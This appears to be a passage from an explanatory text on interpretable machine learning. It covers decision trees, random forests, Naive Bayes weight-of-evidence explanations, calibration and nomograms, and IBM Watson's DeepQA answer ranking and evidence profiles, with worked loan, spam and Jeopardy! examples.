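The new tree gives the same output as the old one for every possible applicant, so the two are equally accurate on any data. But Carla's path has gone from two tests to one, and the confidence of her prediction has risen from 75% to 85%, although nothing about her or any past borrower with a high income has changed. Her sufficient reason and counterfactual depend only on the tree's outputs, so they are the same as before. This is a good argument for reporting them alongside the path or in place of it.

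Equally accurate trees can also give different outputs for the same applicant. Suppose the bank also recorded whether each borrower owned a home, and 20 of the 60 high-debt borrowers did, of whom 15 repaid. Home ownership would then separate the high-debt loans exactly as well as income does, and the program would choose between them by an arbitrary rule, such as which column came first. Either tree would give the right output for 82 of the 100 past loans. But the tree that tests income would approve Carla, while the one that tests home ownership would refuse her because she rents.

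Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Each tree's explanation would be faithful to that tree, but Carla would not learn from either one that an equally accurate tree would have given her a different result. A bank could find this out by training several trees and comparing their results for her.

The income tree and the home-ownership tree are the same size and make the same number of errors, so searching for the best small tree does not decide between them. The search is also slower, with IAI taking 70 seconds per dataset on average and ITI about a tenth of a second.

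### When hundreds of trees vote

People often combine many trees to get steadier and more accurate outputs. In a random forest, the program trains each tree on a different random sample of the records and chooses each split from only some of the features. It then takes a majority vote of the trees' outputs. In boosting, the program trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their scores.

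The trace of a forest is still faithful, but it is too long to use. A forest of 500 trees, each ten tests deep, could apply 5,000 tests to one applicant. Picking one tree's path as the explanation does not work either, as a forest of three small trees shows:

- The loan tree approves anyone with low debt or a high income.
- The income tree approves anyone with a high income.
- The home tree approves anyone who owns a home.

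Finn has low debt, a low income and a home. The loan tree and the home tree approve him and the income tree rejects him, so he gets the loan by two votes to one. His path in the loan tree is "low debt, so approved". But low debt is not enough in the forest, because he would have lost the vote without the home. His sufficient reason is low debt together with owning a home, and no tree in the forest contains that rule.

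To find such a reason, a program has to check which votes are possible together. Three trees with three leaves each have up to 27 combinations of leaves, and each added tree multiplies that number. The simple search that repairs a single path no longer works, so researchers use general-purpose logic solvers. Confidence also changes meaning. If 350 of 500 trees vote to approve, the 70% confidence measures agreement among the trees and isn't based on any single group of past borrowers.

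*VisRuler* (2021) is a tool that helps people pick useful rules out of a forest by displaying decision paths from both voting and boosted trees. In its user study, participants watched an 18-minute tutorial and then answered questions. The two slowest questions took just over six minutes each on average, though nearly all of the participants' answers were correct. That may be acceptable for an analyst checking a model, but it is a long time for a loan officer with a customer waiting.

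### How well people read trees

Several experiments have tested whether people can use trees, and they mostly support the view that short paths are easy to follow. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared trees with lists of rules and with decision tables, in which every case matches exactly one entry. Business students new to all three formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The experiment recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. The results favoured the tables, so a tree may not be the best way to display its own rules.

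Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with between 3 and 11 leaves. The respondents used trees to classify a case described in a table and to explain, validate or discover something, and they also rated and compared trees. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to look to answer the question, and less on the number of leaves or the depth of the whole tree. This suggests that someone can understand one refusal from a large tree if the path to it is short. It also gives a reason to remove unnecessary tests.

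Other studies suggest that shorter is not always better. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews an experiment in which students judged trees and rule lists learned from different datasets. Larger models were harder to understand for data on contact lenses, a subject the students knew little about. For data on labour negotiations, larger models were no harder to understand and may have been easier. The same review describes a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected the rules from a tree because they were too short. These findings concern what people find convincing, and a physician may well want to see a symptom that the tree did not need to test.

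In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people used a decision tree, a list of rules or a simplified neural network to make a series of decisions by hand. They rated the tree and the list as easier to use and interpret than the network, and they finished faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said that they would have given up if they had had to use it.

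Whether a tree helps more than plain text depends on the reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) asked 231 people to predict what a program would do from a tree, a piece of code or a written description. Overall, people predicted better with the tree than with the text. But people with little computing experience did better with a version of the text than with the tree. Most people who receive a loan decision probably belong to this group.

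In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people sorted records into categories using patterns taken from a decision tree. They did well when they could see the patterns but were much less accurate when they had to work from memory. A bank that explains a refusal by telephone should therefore expect its customer to remember less than she would from a letter.

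People may prefer different formats even when they understand all of them. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of writing short rules for loan and fraud decisions. Between 92% and 100% of answers about how a condition affected the output were correct. Finance and risk professionals chose, in 57% of their assessments, a rule labelled "directional", while AI researchers preferred rules that award points in 72% of theirs.

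## Naive Bayes: how much each feature counted

The path through a decision tree lists the tests a case went through, but not how much each one counted. Naive Bayes uses every feature for every output, and each feature adds or subtracts a definite amount. Kononenko (1992) listed this among the method's advantages in *Naive Bayesian Classifier and Continuous Attributes*, because people can explain a classification as a sum of information gains.

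### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Suppose a filter has to decide whether a message is spam. Write *x* for the message's features, such as which words it contains. Bayes' rule gives

P(spam | *x*) = P(spam) × P(*x* | spam) / P(*x*).

The same rule gives the probability that the message is not spam. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(*x*) and leaves the odds:

P(spam | *x*) / P(not spam | *x*) = [P(spam) / P(not spam)] × [P(*x* | spam) / P(*x* | not spam)].

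P(*x* | spam), the share of spam messages that have exactly this combination of features, is hard to estimate directly. A thousand words that can each be present or absent have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no collection of messages covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Naive Bayes avoids this problem by assuming that the features are independent given the class. For example, the model treats spam messages containing "free" as just as likely to contain "winner" as other spam messages, and it makes the same assumption about legitimate messages. P(*x* | spam) is then the product of one probability per feature, each of which the filter can estimate by counting.

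Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(not spam)] + the sum over all features of log [P(*xᵢ* | spam) / P(*xᵢ* | not spam)].

The first term is the prior log-odds, before the filter processes the message. Each other term is one feature's contribution. Statisticians call this the weight of evidence, a name I. J. Good popularized from 1950 onwards. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with fever as evidence of flu. A weight of log 2 means that a fever doubles the odds of flu, however common flu is, or equivalently that fever is twice as likely in someone with flu as in someone without it.

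### Three words in a message

Take a filter that checks for three words. In its training data 40% of messages were spam, and the words appeared in these shares of each class:

| Term | Spam | Not spam | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| "free" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | +1.79 |
| "meeting" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| "winner" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | +2.30 |
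| All three present | | | 8 | +2.08 |

(The logarithms are natural, and the last column is off by 0.01 because of rounding.) The odds are 8 to 1, so the probability of spam is 8/9, or 0.89. The last column is a complete account of how the filter reached that figure. These contributions are the same in any order, unlike the shares of MYCIN's rules, which depended on the order in which the rules fired.

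The features' contributions are measured in log-odds, but people tend to think in percentages. "Winner" always multiplies the odds by ten. In this message, that raises the probability from 44% to 89%. If the odds had already been 80 to 1, it would have raised the probability from 98.8% to 99.9%. A display that reported "winner: +44 percentage points" would therefore be correct only for this message, and only if "winner" were counted last.

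The prior matters as much as any word. The three words together multiply the odds by 12. If only 5% of messages were spam, the prior odds would be 1 to 19, the final odds would be 12 to 19, and the filter would let the message through with a spam probability of 39%. The words' contributions would be unchanged, so an explanation that listed only those contributions could not account for the different output.

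This version of the method also counts absent words. If "winner" is absent, the ratio is 0.90/0.99, which contributes −0.10 to the log-odds. If it is present, it contributes 2.30 compared with not checking for the word at all. Deleting it would lower the log-odds by 2.40, because the filter would then also count its absence. The second figure is the right one for a counterfactual. Deleting "winner" would lower the odds to 0.73, and deleting "free" instead would lower them to 0.98, so either change would get the message through. Deleting "meeting" would raise the odds to about 44.

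### Which words were enough

We can test whether some of the words are a sufficient reason for the spam classification by keeping their values fixed and giving every other word the value that counts most against spam. If the odds still favour spam, the fixed words are a sufficient reason, because no values of the other words can change the output.

For "free" and "meeting" the worst values are absent (a ratio of 0.74) and present (0.2). For "winner" it is absent (0.91). The results are:

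- **"Free" and "winner" fixed:** 0.67 × 6 × 10 × 0.2 = 8. The output stays "spam".
- **Only "winner" fixed:** 0.67 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.98. The output changes.
- **Only "free" fixed:** 0.67 × 6 × 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.73. The output changes.

"Free" and "winner" together are therefore the only sufficient reason for this message's classification. "Meeting" cannot be part of it because its presence was already the worst case.

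A common way to shorten the list of contributions is to keep only those with a large enough weight. Good suggested 2 as a rule of thumb, which means that the evidence is at least 7.4 times as likely under one class as under the other. Only "winner" meets that threshold in this message, so the shortened list would omit another word without which the filter would have let the message through.

### Finding the smallest sufficient reason

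With three words, a person can try every subset. With 60 there are more than a billion billion. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, show that sorting the features is enough:

1. For each feature, subtract its lowest possible contribution from its actual one. The difference is the most that the log-odds could fall if that feature were free to vary.
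2. Add the prior and every feature's lowest contribution. The total is the log-odds in the worst case.
3. Sort the features by the differences, largest first.
4. Fix the features one at a time in that order, adding each difference back, until the total is above zero.

In the spam message, the differences are 2.40 for "winner", 2.10 for "free" and 0 for "meeting", and the worst-case total is −2.42. Fixing "winner" raises the total to −0.02, just below zero, and fixing "free" as well raises it to 2.08.

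This gives a sufficient reason with the fewest possible features. Any other set of the same size adds back at most as much, so if the two largest differences fall short, every pair does. The argument works because each feature adds one item to the explanation. If some features took more effort to report than others, we would have to choose them by both effort and value. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

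Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features (log-linear time). Finding the smallest reason is NP-hard for a decision tree.

In a second example from the same paper, the classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young from which of four stations the person likes. The prior odds are 9 to 1 against. This listener likes the first and third stations but not the other two, which brings the odds to about 12.6 to 1 in favour of "young", a probability of about 93%. Liking the first station and disliking the second are enough for that prediction, whatever the person thinks of the other two. But in the worst case for those two, the odds are only about 1.05 to 1, or about 51%. Reporting the shortened reason with the original 93% would therefore overstate what the reason guarantees, the same mistake the bank could have made with Carla's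 confidence.

### The slower method through a decision diagram

Two years earlier, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, found sufficient reasons by first turning the whole model into a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that branches can rejoin. Their program adds one feature at a time and merges any two points from which the remaining features would always lead to the same outputs. This method turned the pregnancy model described earlier into a graph that gives identical answers.

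With yes-or-no features, the diagram's maximum size doubles with every two features added, and Shih and colleagues proved that building it is NP-hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues tried this method on Naive Bayes models for 37 datasets. It finished for nine of them, taking between 1 and 4,300 seconds. For the other 28, it ran out of memory (32 gigabytes) or time (two hours). Their own program needed at most a few tens of microseconds for one explanation. On the nine models, it listed all the sufficient reasons between 4 and 20 times faster than the diagram method, even excluding the time spent building the diagrams.

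With a finished diagram, people can answer questions about the whole model that they can't answer by sorting the words of one message. Shih and colleagues built a diagram for a model that guesses a US congressman's party from 16 votes with 91% accuracy. They used it to find that the model would label 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records as Republican.

They also listed every sufficient reason the model could ever have for an output. There are 506, and the shortest contain nine votes:

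| Votes in the reason | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | 35 | 308 | 143 | 19 | 1 |

So every sufficient reason for an output of this model includes at least nine of the 16 votes. When many features each count a little, it takes many of them to outweigh the rest if the rest all favor the opposite output. One Republican's record had 30 sufficient reasons, two of them with nine votes.

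For the 37 models, Marques-Silva and colleagues found far more reasons still, about 29,000 per input on average across 94,174 inputs, with their program set to list up to a million for each. They used these lists to see which features recur, and so to check Anchor, a post-hoc method that searches for feature values which nearly always produce the same output. On data about incomes and spam, Anchor's features mostly matched the common ones, but in more than 2,000 cases none of them did. Anchor took 1.55 seconds per explanation and SHAP almost 100, so there seems little point in using either for Naive Bayes.

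### The same evidence counted twice

Now suppose the filter also checks for "prize", and that in this mail "prize" appears in exactly the messages that contain "winner". Both words then have the same probabilities, 0.10 and 0.01, and the same contribution of +2.30. Adding "prize" raises the odds for the message from 8 to 80, and the probability from 89% to 98.8%, even though it provides no new information once the filter has found "winner".

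The explanation is still faithful, because the filter did add 2.30 for each word. A list that gave "prize" a value of zero would misreport the sum. The mistake is in the filter's method, since adding these values assumes that each word is separate evidence.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a general formula for weight of evidence that takes the features in some order and weighs each one given those before it. Once "winner" is known, "prize" has a probability of 1 in both classes, so its ratio is 1 and its weight is 0. The error in Naive Bayes comes from weighing each feature without taking the earlier ones into account. However, the weights in the general formula depend on the order of the features. If "prize" comes first, its weight is 2.30 and the weight of "winner" is 0.

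Double counting can change outputs as well as confidence. A message with "winner" and "meeting" but not "free" had spam odds of 0.98, so the original filter let it through. With "prize" added, the odds are 9.8, a spam probability of 91%, and the filter blocks it. Double counting also makes "winner" and "prize" together a sufficient reason to block a message, even without "free", although the two words carry the same information in this mail.

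Real data have milder overlaps. Možina, Demšar and colleagues, in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, fitted a model to records of the 2,201 people aboard the *Titanic*, 711 of whom survived. Its features were age, sex and status, meaning first, second or third class or membership of the crew. From their counts, an adult man in the crew gets these terms:

| Term | Log-odds of survival |
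|---|---|
| Prior | −0.74 |
| Crew | −0.42 |
| Male | −0.57 |
| Adult | −0.05 |
| Total | −1.78 |

That is a survival probability of about 14%. But 24% of the whole crew survived, and the crew were all adults and mostly men. The −0.42 for being crew already reflects the low survival of men, and the model then subtracts another 0.57 for being male.

Možina and colleagues compared Naive Bayes with logistic regression. Both add up one weighted term per feature, as IBM Watson did with its evidence scores, but logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can divide the weight between two features that carry the same information. The features' contributions looked very similar in the two models, with a noticeable difference only for the crew.

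### Calibration

When features overlap, Naive Bayes counts some evidence twice and tends to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Its choice of class suffers less, because the class depends only on whether the log-odds are above or below zero, and double counting often pushes them further in the direction they were already going. A mail filter can therefore sort well even when its probabilities are much too extreme. Možina and colleagues note that such models often match or beat more complex ones despite the independence assumption.

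Calibration corrects the probabilities after training. A developer runs the model on messages it was not trained on, groups them by predicted probability, and checks how many in each group were spam. If only 90% of the messages with a prediction of 99% were spam, the program reports 90% instead. One common method multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, choosing both to fit the observed results. The explanation stays simple because every contribution is multiplied by the same number, and the results plus the added number still sum to the new log-odds.

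If every word in a filter had exactly one duplicate, calibration could correct the scores perfectly by halving the log-odds and adding back half of the prior log-odds. Usually only some words have duplicates, so calibration can only be right on average. Suppose two messages both have odds of 80. One contains the duplicates "winner" and "prize", and its correct odds are 8. The other contains only independent words, so its odds of 80 are correct. A calibration program uses only the final score, so it has to treat both messages alike. If such messages are equally common, it will report 94% for each, when the correct figures are 89% for the first and 98.8% for the second.

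Calibration also doesn't change the relative sizes of the contributions, so "winner" and "prize" would still count for more than twice as much as "free". Removing one of the duplicates before training corrects both the probability and the explanation, but this requires someone to notice the overlap.

### Redundant features in other models

Overlapping features also make it hard to judge explanations of models that do not add up weights. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with three informative features and seven redundant ones, made by mixing those three and adding an adjustable amount of noise. They trained a random forest on the data and explained its outputs with LIME and SHAP.

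Here weight of evidence measures support for a claim about an explanation, such as "these three features matter most". LIME relies on random sampling, so its explanations vary from run to run, and Conti and colleagues ran it 50 times on each input. They first give a claim about three features a probability of 1/8, as if each feature had an even chance of mattering. If 40 of the 50 runs then picked exactly those three, the odds for the claim would rise from 1/7 to 4. The weight of evidence would be the log of that 28-fold increase, or about 3.3. If all 50 runs picked them, the weight would be infinite.

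With little noise, LIME's choices agreed much better with the features the forest relied on than with the three informative ones. LIME accurately described a model that used the redundant features. As the noise grew, the forest had to rely on the informative features, and the two measures converged. At moderate noise, LIME matched the informative features better than it matched the forest, so its explanations looked correct when checked against the data but misdescribed the model. Conti and colleagues suggest that LIME sampled too wide an area around each input. Narrowing that area reduced the gap.

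Calling three features the true ones is questionable when the noise is near zero, because a nearly exact mixture of informative features carries much the same information as they do. Similarly, nothing in the mail shows that "winner" is the real evidence and "prize" the copy. The method also requires an exact match between sets of features, so a run that gets two of the three right receives no credit.

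### Nomograms and evidence bars

Because the model is a sum, people can draw it as a nomogram, a chart for working out a formula's result without a calculator. The French mathematician Maurice d'Ocagne invented nomograms in 1891. Možina and colleagues drew one for their *Titanic* model. Each feature has a horizontal line, with its values placed according to their contributions. They rescaled the contributions so that the largest, 1.74 for being female, became 100 points. The reader adds up a passenger's points and finds the total on a scale at the bottom, which gives the probability of survival.

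Being a child scores slightly under 50 points, which raises the probability of survival from 32% to about 52%. Travelling in first class adds about 70 points and raises the child's probability to about 80%. An unknown feature scores 0, so the chart can still be used when information is missing. The chart also summarizes the whole model, because a longer line means that the feature can make more difference.

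The chart can also show how far to trust each contribution. For a woman in first class, it gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 0.92. The interval accounts for the uncertainty from counting a limited number of passengers but not for errors from the independence assumption, so the true figure for a group may lie well outside a narrow interval.

These intervals are most useful for rare features. Suppose a word appeared in 3 of 1,000 spam messages and in none of 1,000 legitimate ones. The ratio would be infinite, and that word alone would cause every message containing it to be classified as spam. Developers prevent this by adding a small number to every count, which is called smoothing. Adding 1 gives a ratio of 4 and a contribution of 1.39, while adding 0.1 gives a ratio of 31 and a contribution of 3.43. Either figure would be accurate in a list of contributions, but most of the difference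 between them comes from the developer's choice rather than the mail.

An older program, Evidence Visualizer, used pie charts and bars for the same purpose. Možina and colleagues argue that people compare positions along a line more accurately than slices of a pie or shades of colour, but concede that a nomogram shows only one class at a time. They built theirs into Orange, a data analysis program whose *Nomogram* documentation describes an interactive version for Naive Bayes and logistic regression.

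An evidence bar chart explains one output instead of the whole model. Each feature gets a bar, blue if it supports the output and red if it opposes it, and the bars are sorted by size. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) uses such a chart to explain why a Naive Bayes model classified a breast tumour as malignant. The prior and the cells' radius and area counted slightly against this, but the cells' concavity and compactness counted strongly for it. Grouping 30 measurements into 10 bars keeps the chart short. It also suits features that overlap, since the reader sees one total for related measurements, but that total still includes any double counting.

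### What users did with the weights

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a prototype that lets people change the weights in a Naive Bayes model as well as see them. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders, such as hockey and baseball. For each message, it displays the words that counted. A word's colour shows which folder it favours, and its size shows how strongly. Below the words, a bar chart shows how many messages each folder holds, which is the prior. The last part shows how the words and the prior combine into a probability.

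This version counts how often each word occurs and ignores absent words, so the display shows everything that affected the result. Kulesza and colleagues kept the explanation short by reducing the number of words in the model itself. They reject training a model on 10,000 words and showing users only the top ten, because that explanation would be incomplete.

Users can adjust a word's importance if they disagree with it, and can add or remove words. For example, an engineer might want a colleague's messages about hockey in one folder and those about work in another. If she could only move messages between folders, the program might learn that everything from him belongs in the hockey folder. By changing the words, she can show that she moved a message because it was about hockey, not because he sent it.

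People who used EluciDebug understood the program 52% better than people who used a conventional system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is some of the best evidence that additive explanations help with a practical task, and the study measured understanding rather than approval. But EluciDebug also gave people a new way to make corrections, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain in efficiency came from the explanations alone.

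Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested evidence bars on ten machine learning practitioners. The model was a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories, so the program had to estimate the weights. With Naive Bayes, it could have read them directly from the model. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, participants used the bars to answer questions such as which aspects of an article contributed most to its category.

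Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities, and on average participants spent a third of the tutorial on them. Most ignored the priors or used them wrongly. This fits the base rate fallacy, in which people judge how likely something is from the evidence at hand and neglect how common it is in general. In the spam example, someone who made this error would miss the difference between a filter that blocks the message and one that lets it through. Participants were still able to answer the later questions for which priors mattered, perhaps because the charts already included the priors.

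Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that log-odds suit human judgement, citing psychological research in which people were less biased when they gave answers in log-odds. But on a scale from 0 to 7, participants in their own study rated their familiarity with log-odds ratios at only 3.2 and with weight of evidence at 0.9. Most understood the idea by the end, and those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to answer more accurately. Two gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. With the spam filter, that would be like taking the −1.61 beside "meeting" to mean the message did not contain the word.

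## IBM Watson on Jeopardy!: the evidence behind an answer

Like Naive Bayes, IBM Watson added up weighted evidence, but its evidence came from hundreds of text-analysis algorithms instead of a table of word counts. In February 2011, Watson beat two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* Contestants race to press a buzzer after hearing a clue and lose money if they answer wrongly, so Watson had to estimate in about three seconds how likely its best answer was to be correct.

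DeepQA, the software behind Watson, calculated this confidence from scores for each possible answer. IBM's developers designed a display of those scores, called the evidence profile, to explain why one answer ranked above another.

### From one clue to a hundred candidates

One clue that Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, use to describe the system is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon. DeepQA handles a clue like this in five stages:

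1. It analyses the question. Programs parse the grammar and look for the part of the clue that the answer would replace, which here is "he". They also look for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "country". A sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different types, too many for the developers to prepare for each one.
2. It searches its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and takes document titles and names from the results as candidate answers. This produces several hundred candidates.
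3. It runs quick tests, such as whether a candidate seems to be the right type of thing, and lets about 100 candidates through to the slower analysis.
4. It searches again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate's name to the words of the clue. More than 50 scoring components then rate how well the resulting passages and other data support the candidate.
5. It merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and a learned model turns each candidate's scores into a confidence.

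An early version took two hours per clue on a single processor. Spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores cut this to three to five seconds. By 2010, Watson got about 85% of its answers right when it attempted only the 70% of test clues it was most confident about.

The search stage limits what Watson can get right and what it can explain. The correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. If the search misses an answer, the later stages never score it, so Watson would have no evidence to display. The only explanation would be that the search didn't find that answer. MYCIN, by contrast, could sometimes identify the condition that had ruled out an organism.

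### One passage, two candidates

One passage that Watson retrieved for the pardon clue was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". It contains two candidates, Nixon and Ford, and Ferrucci and colleagues describe how three scorers would rate them:

| What the scorer measures | Nixon compared with Ford |
|---|---|
| How many words the clue and passage share, with rarer words counting for more | Nearly the same |
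| How long the matching stretches of text are, such as the date | Nearly the same |
| Whether the candidate has the same role in the passage as in the clue | Nixon scores higher |

The third scorer compares logical forms, which are diagrams of how the words in a sentence relate. The clue is about someone who received a pardon, and the passage says that Ford pardoned Nixon.

If Watson's explanation for "Nixon" were that the passage closely matched the clue, it would be accurate but would apply equally well to "Ford". A user who wants to know why Watson ranked Nixon above Ford needs to see the evidence on which the two answers differ.

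Watson also uses dates to separate candidate answers. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, its two most likely answers were Thoreau and Cervantes. A program that compares dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born more than 200 years later. Cervantes, the correct answer, lived from 1547 to 1616. Another program compares places, so for a question about an Asian city, it adds support for Beijing but not for Sydney.

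### Rules that find evidence

Watson contained many hand-written rules, so it may seem like a much larger MYCIN. In *Natural Language Processing With Prolog in the IBM Watson System*, Lally and Fodor (2011) explain how the developers wrote some of these rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their example is a clue about a poet who had once worked at a Yukon bank. In 1907, according to the clue, he published *Songs of a Sourdough*.

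The parser first records that "published" is a verb, with "he" as its subject and the title as its object. A simplified version of one rule is:

*A* is the author of *C* if a verb such as "write" or "publish" has *A* as its subject and *C* as its object, *A* could be an author, and *C* could be a composition.

This rule applies, so the system records that "he" is the author of *Songs of a Sourdough*. Suppose it also finds the text "Songs of a Sourdough by Robert W. Service". The first rule does not apply to this text because it has no verb, but a second rule covers a composition followed by "by" and a possible author. The system has now found the same relation in the clue and the text, which gives good support to Robert W. Service as the answer.

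A trace of these two rules would be as faithful as a MYCIN trace, but it would explain only one piece of evidence. The rules matched the authorship and did not use the Yukon, the bank or the year. No rule concludes that the answer must be Service because this passage supports him. Even the date check that counted against Thoreau only supplies a score for the final calculation.

Watson also did not rely mainly on looking up facts in databases, which Ferrucci and colleagues report could effectively answer fewer than 2% of clues. The clues covered too many kinds of relation and expressed them in too many ways. A database-only system that the developers tested gave more accurate confidence estimates than a plain text search when it recognized the people and things in a clue, but it could answer far fewer clues.

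### The learned sum

The final decision comes from logistic regression, the method that Možina and colleagues compared with Naive Bayes on the *Titanic* data. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, give its formula. If a candidate has the feature values *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, its confidence is

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₘ*x*ₘ.

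Each feature *x* is a score for the candidate or a fact about the question, and each β is a weight. The sum *s* is the log-odds that the candidate is correct, and the formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Each feature adds its value multiplied by its weight to *s*. Quarc's developers chose its points by hand, but Watson learned its weights from old questions with known answers.

The training set had about 25,000 *Jeopardy!* questions. Pairing each question with its candidate answers gave 5.7 million pairs, or about 228 per question, and each pair had 550 features. The program calculated the feature weights that best separated pairs with correct answers from pairs with incorrect ones.

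Incorrect question-answer pairs outnumbered correct ones by about 94 to 1 in the main stages of ranking, so the developers made each incorrect pair count half as much in training. On its own, this change would roughly double the model's odds that an answer is correct, so an answer with an even chance of being correct would get a confidence of about 67%. The order of the candidates would not change, but the confidences would need calibration.

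Gondek and colleagues also tried neural networks, decision trees, boosting and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently performed better. This fits Rudin's view that a simple model can match or beat an opaque one when its features are meaningful. Much of the difficult work in Watson, though, had already gone into producing the features.

### Combining several passages

A candidate may appear in many passages, each with its own score, but the regression needs a single value for each feature. For some features, the program uses the best score. For many passage scores it uses a decaying sum, which sorts the scores from highest to lowest and halves the weight at each step:

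*p*₀ + *p*₁/2 + *p*₂/4 + …

For passage scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the decaying sum is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2, while an ordinary sum is 1.8. The decaying sum favours a few good passages over many weak ones. For example, ten passages that each score 0.3 have an ordinary sum of 3.0 but a decaying sum of just under 0.6.

A passage's term in this sum can differ from the amount the total would fall without that passage. The best passage supplies 0.8 of the 1.2, but if it were missing, the other two would move up and the total would be 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, a drop of only 0.4. To tell a user how much Watson relied on that passage, the program has to recalculate the sum without it.

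### Seven phases of ranking

Watson does not run the regression only once. Gondek and colleagues describe seven phases for *Jeopardy!*:

| Phase | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Hitlist normalization | Rank all the candidates and keep the best 100 |
| 2. Base | Rank these using weights for the class of question |
| 3. Transfer learning | Adjust the ranking for rare classes of question |
| 4. Answer merging | Combine the evidence for different names of one answer |
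| 5. Elite | Rank the top five candidates again |
| 6. Evidence diffusion | Let some candidates use evidence found for related ones |
| 7. Multi-answers | Join candidates when a clue asks for more than one |

Later phases can use the confidence from earlier ones as a feature. For example, the final question of each game tends to differ from ordinary clues in topic and difficulty, but the developers had too few final questions to train a full model on them. The transfer phase therefore starts from the general model's result and learns how much to adjust it.

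Merging also uses earlier results. If Watson wrongly treats "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy International Airport" as the same answer, it usually keeps the name that ranked higher before the merge. In one practice game, Watson merged "sword" with "Excalibur" and answered "sword". When the host asked it to be more specific, it correctly answered "Excalibur", because it had recorded that name as the more specific one.

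### Building an evidence profile

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* shows roughly how much information an explanation has to condense. With 100 candidate answers, 100 pieces of evidence for each, and up to 100 scores for each piece, one question can produce about a million numbers. A full record would be faithful but too long to read during a game, and few people would want to read it afterwards.

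IBM's patent application for a shorter display, Brown, Chu-Carroll and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence Profiling*, describes these steps:

1. Record the scores that each algorithm gave to a candidate.
2. Group the scores into dimensions that a person can understand, such as location, time, popularity and passage support.
3. Combine the scores in each group and draw the result as a bar that supports or opposes the candidate.
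4. Put two candidates side by side. The display can leave out any dimension that supports both equally.
5. Let the user open a dimension to see the finer scores within it, and then the passages, documents or database facts behind them.
6. Let the user change the weight of a dimension and see how the ranking changes.

The application covers several possible versions of the display, so the system that played on television may not have had every feature.

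Brown and colleagues illustrate the last step with a clue about the "holy" city in Minnesota that is home to Bethel College and Seminary. Both Saint Paul and South Bend have a Bethel College, but only Saint Paul is in Minnesota. A user might not know where either city is, but could tell from the clue that location should count heavily and popularity should not. Increasing the weight of location could then correct a wrong answer. Brown and colleagues also suggest adding a scorer for puns, which could connect "holy" with "Saint".

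### Argentina or Bolivia

The developers' best-known example is the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country". A table of border lengths would answer it with certainty, so Brown and colleagues assume that Watson does not have one. Simple search scores favour Bolivia because news reports often mentioned its border dispute with Chile. Watson ranks Argentina first because Argentina scores higher on location, passage support and source reliability.

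The published chart gives only relative strengths. The contributions in the following table are invented to show how the calculation works, but they follow the same pattern:

| Dimension | Argentina (invented) | Bolivia (invented) | Argentina's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (β₀) | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Type: is it a country? | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Location | +1.8 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Passage support | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
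| Source reliability | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Popularity | +0.3 | +1.2 | −0.9 |
| Total log-odds | +1.2 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Confidence | 77% | 43% | |

The confidences add up to more than 100% because the regression scores each candidate separately. The starting value is the same for both candidates, so it does not affect which one ranks higher, but it does affect their confidences and therefore whether Watson should buzz.

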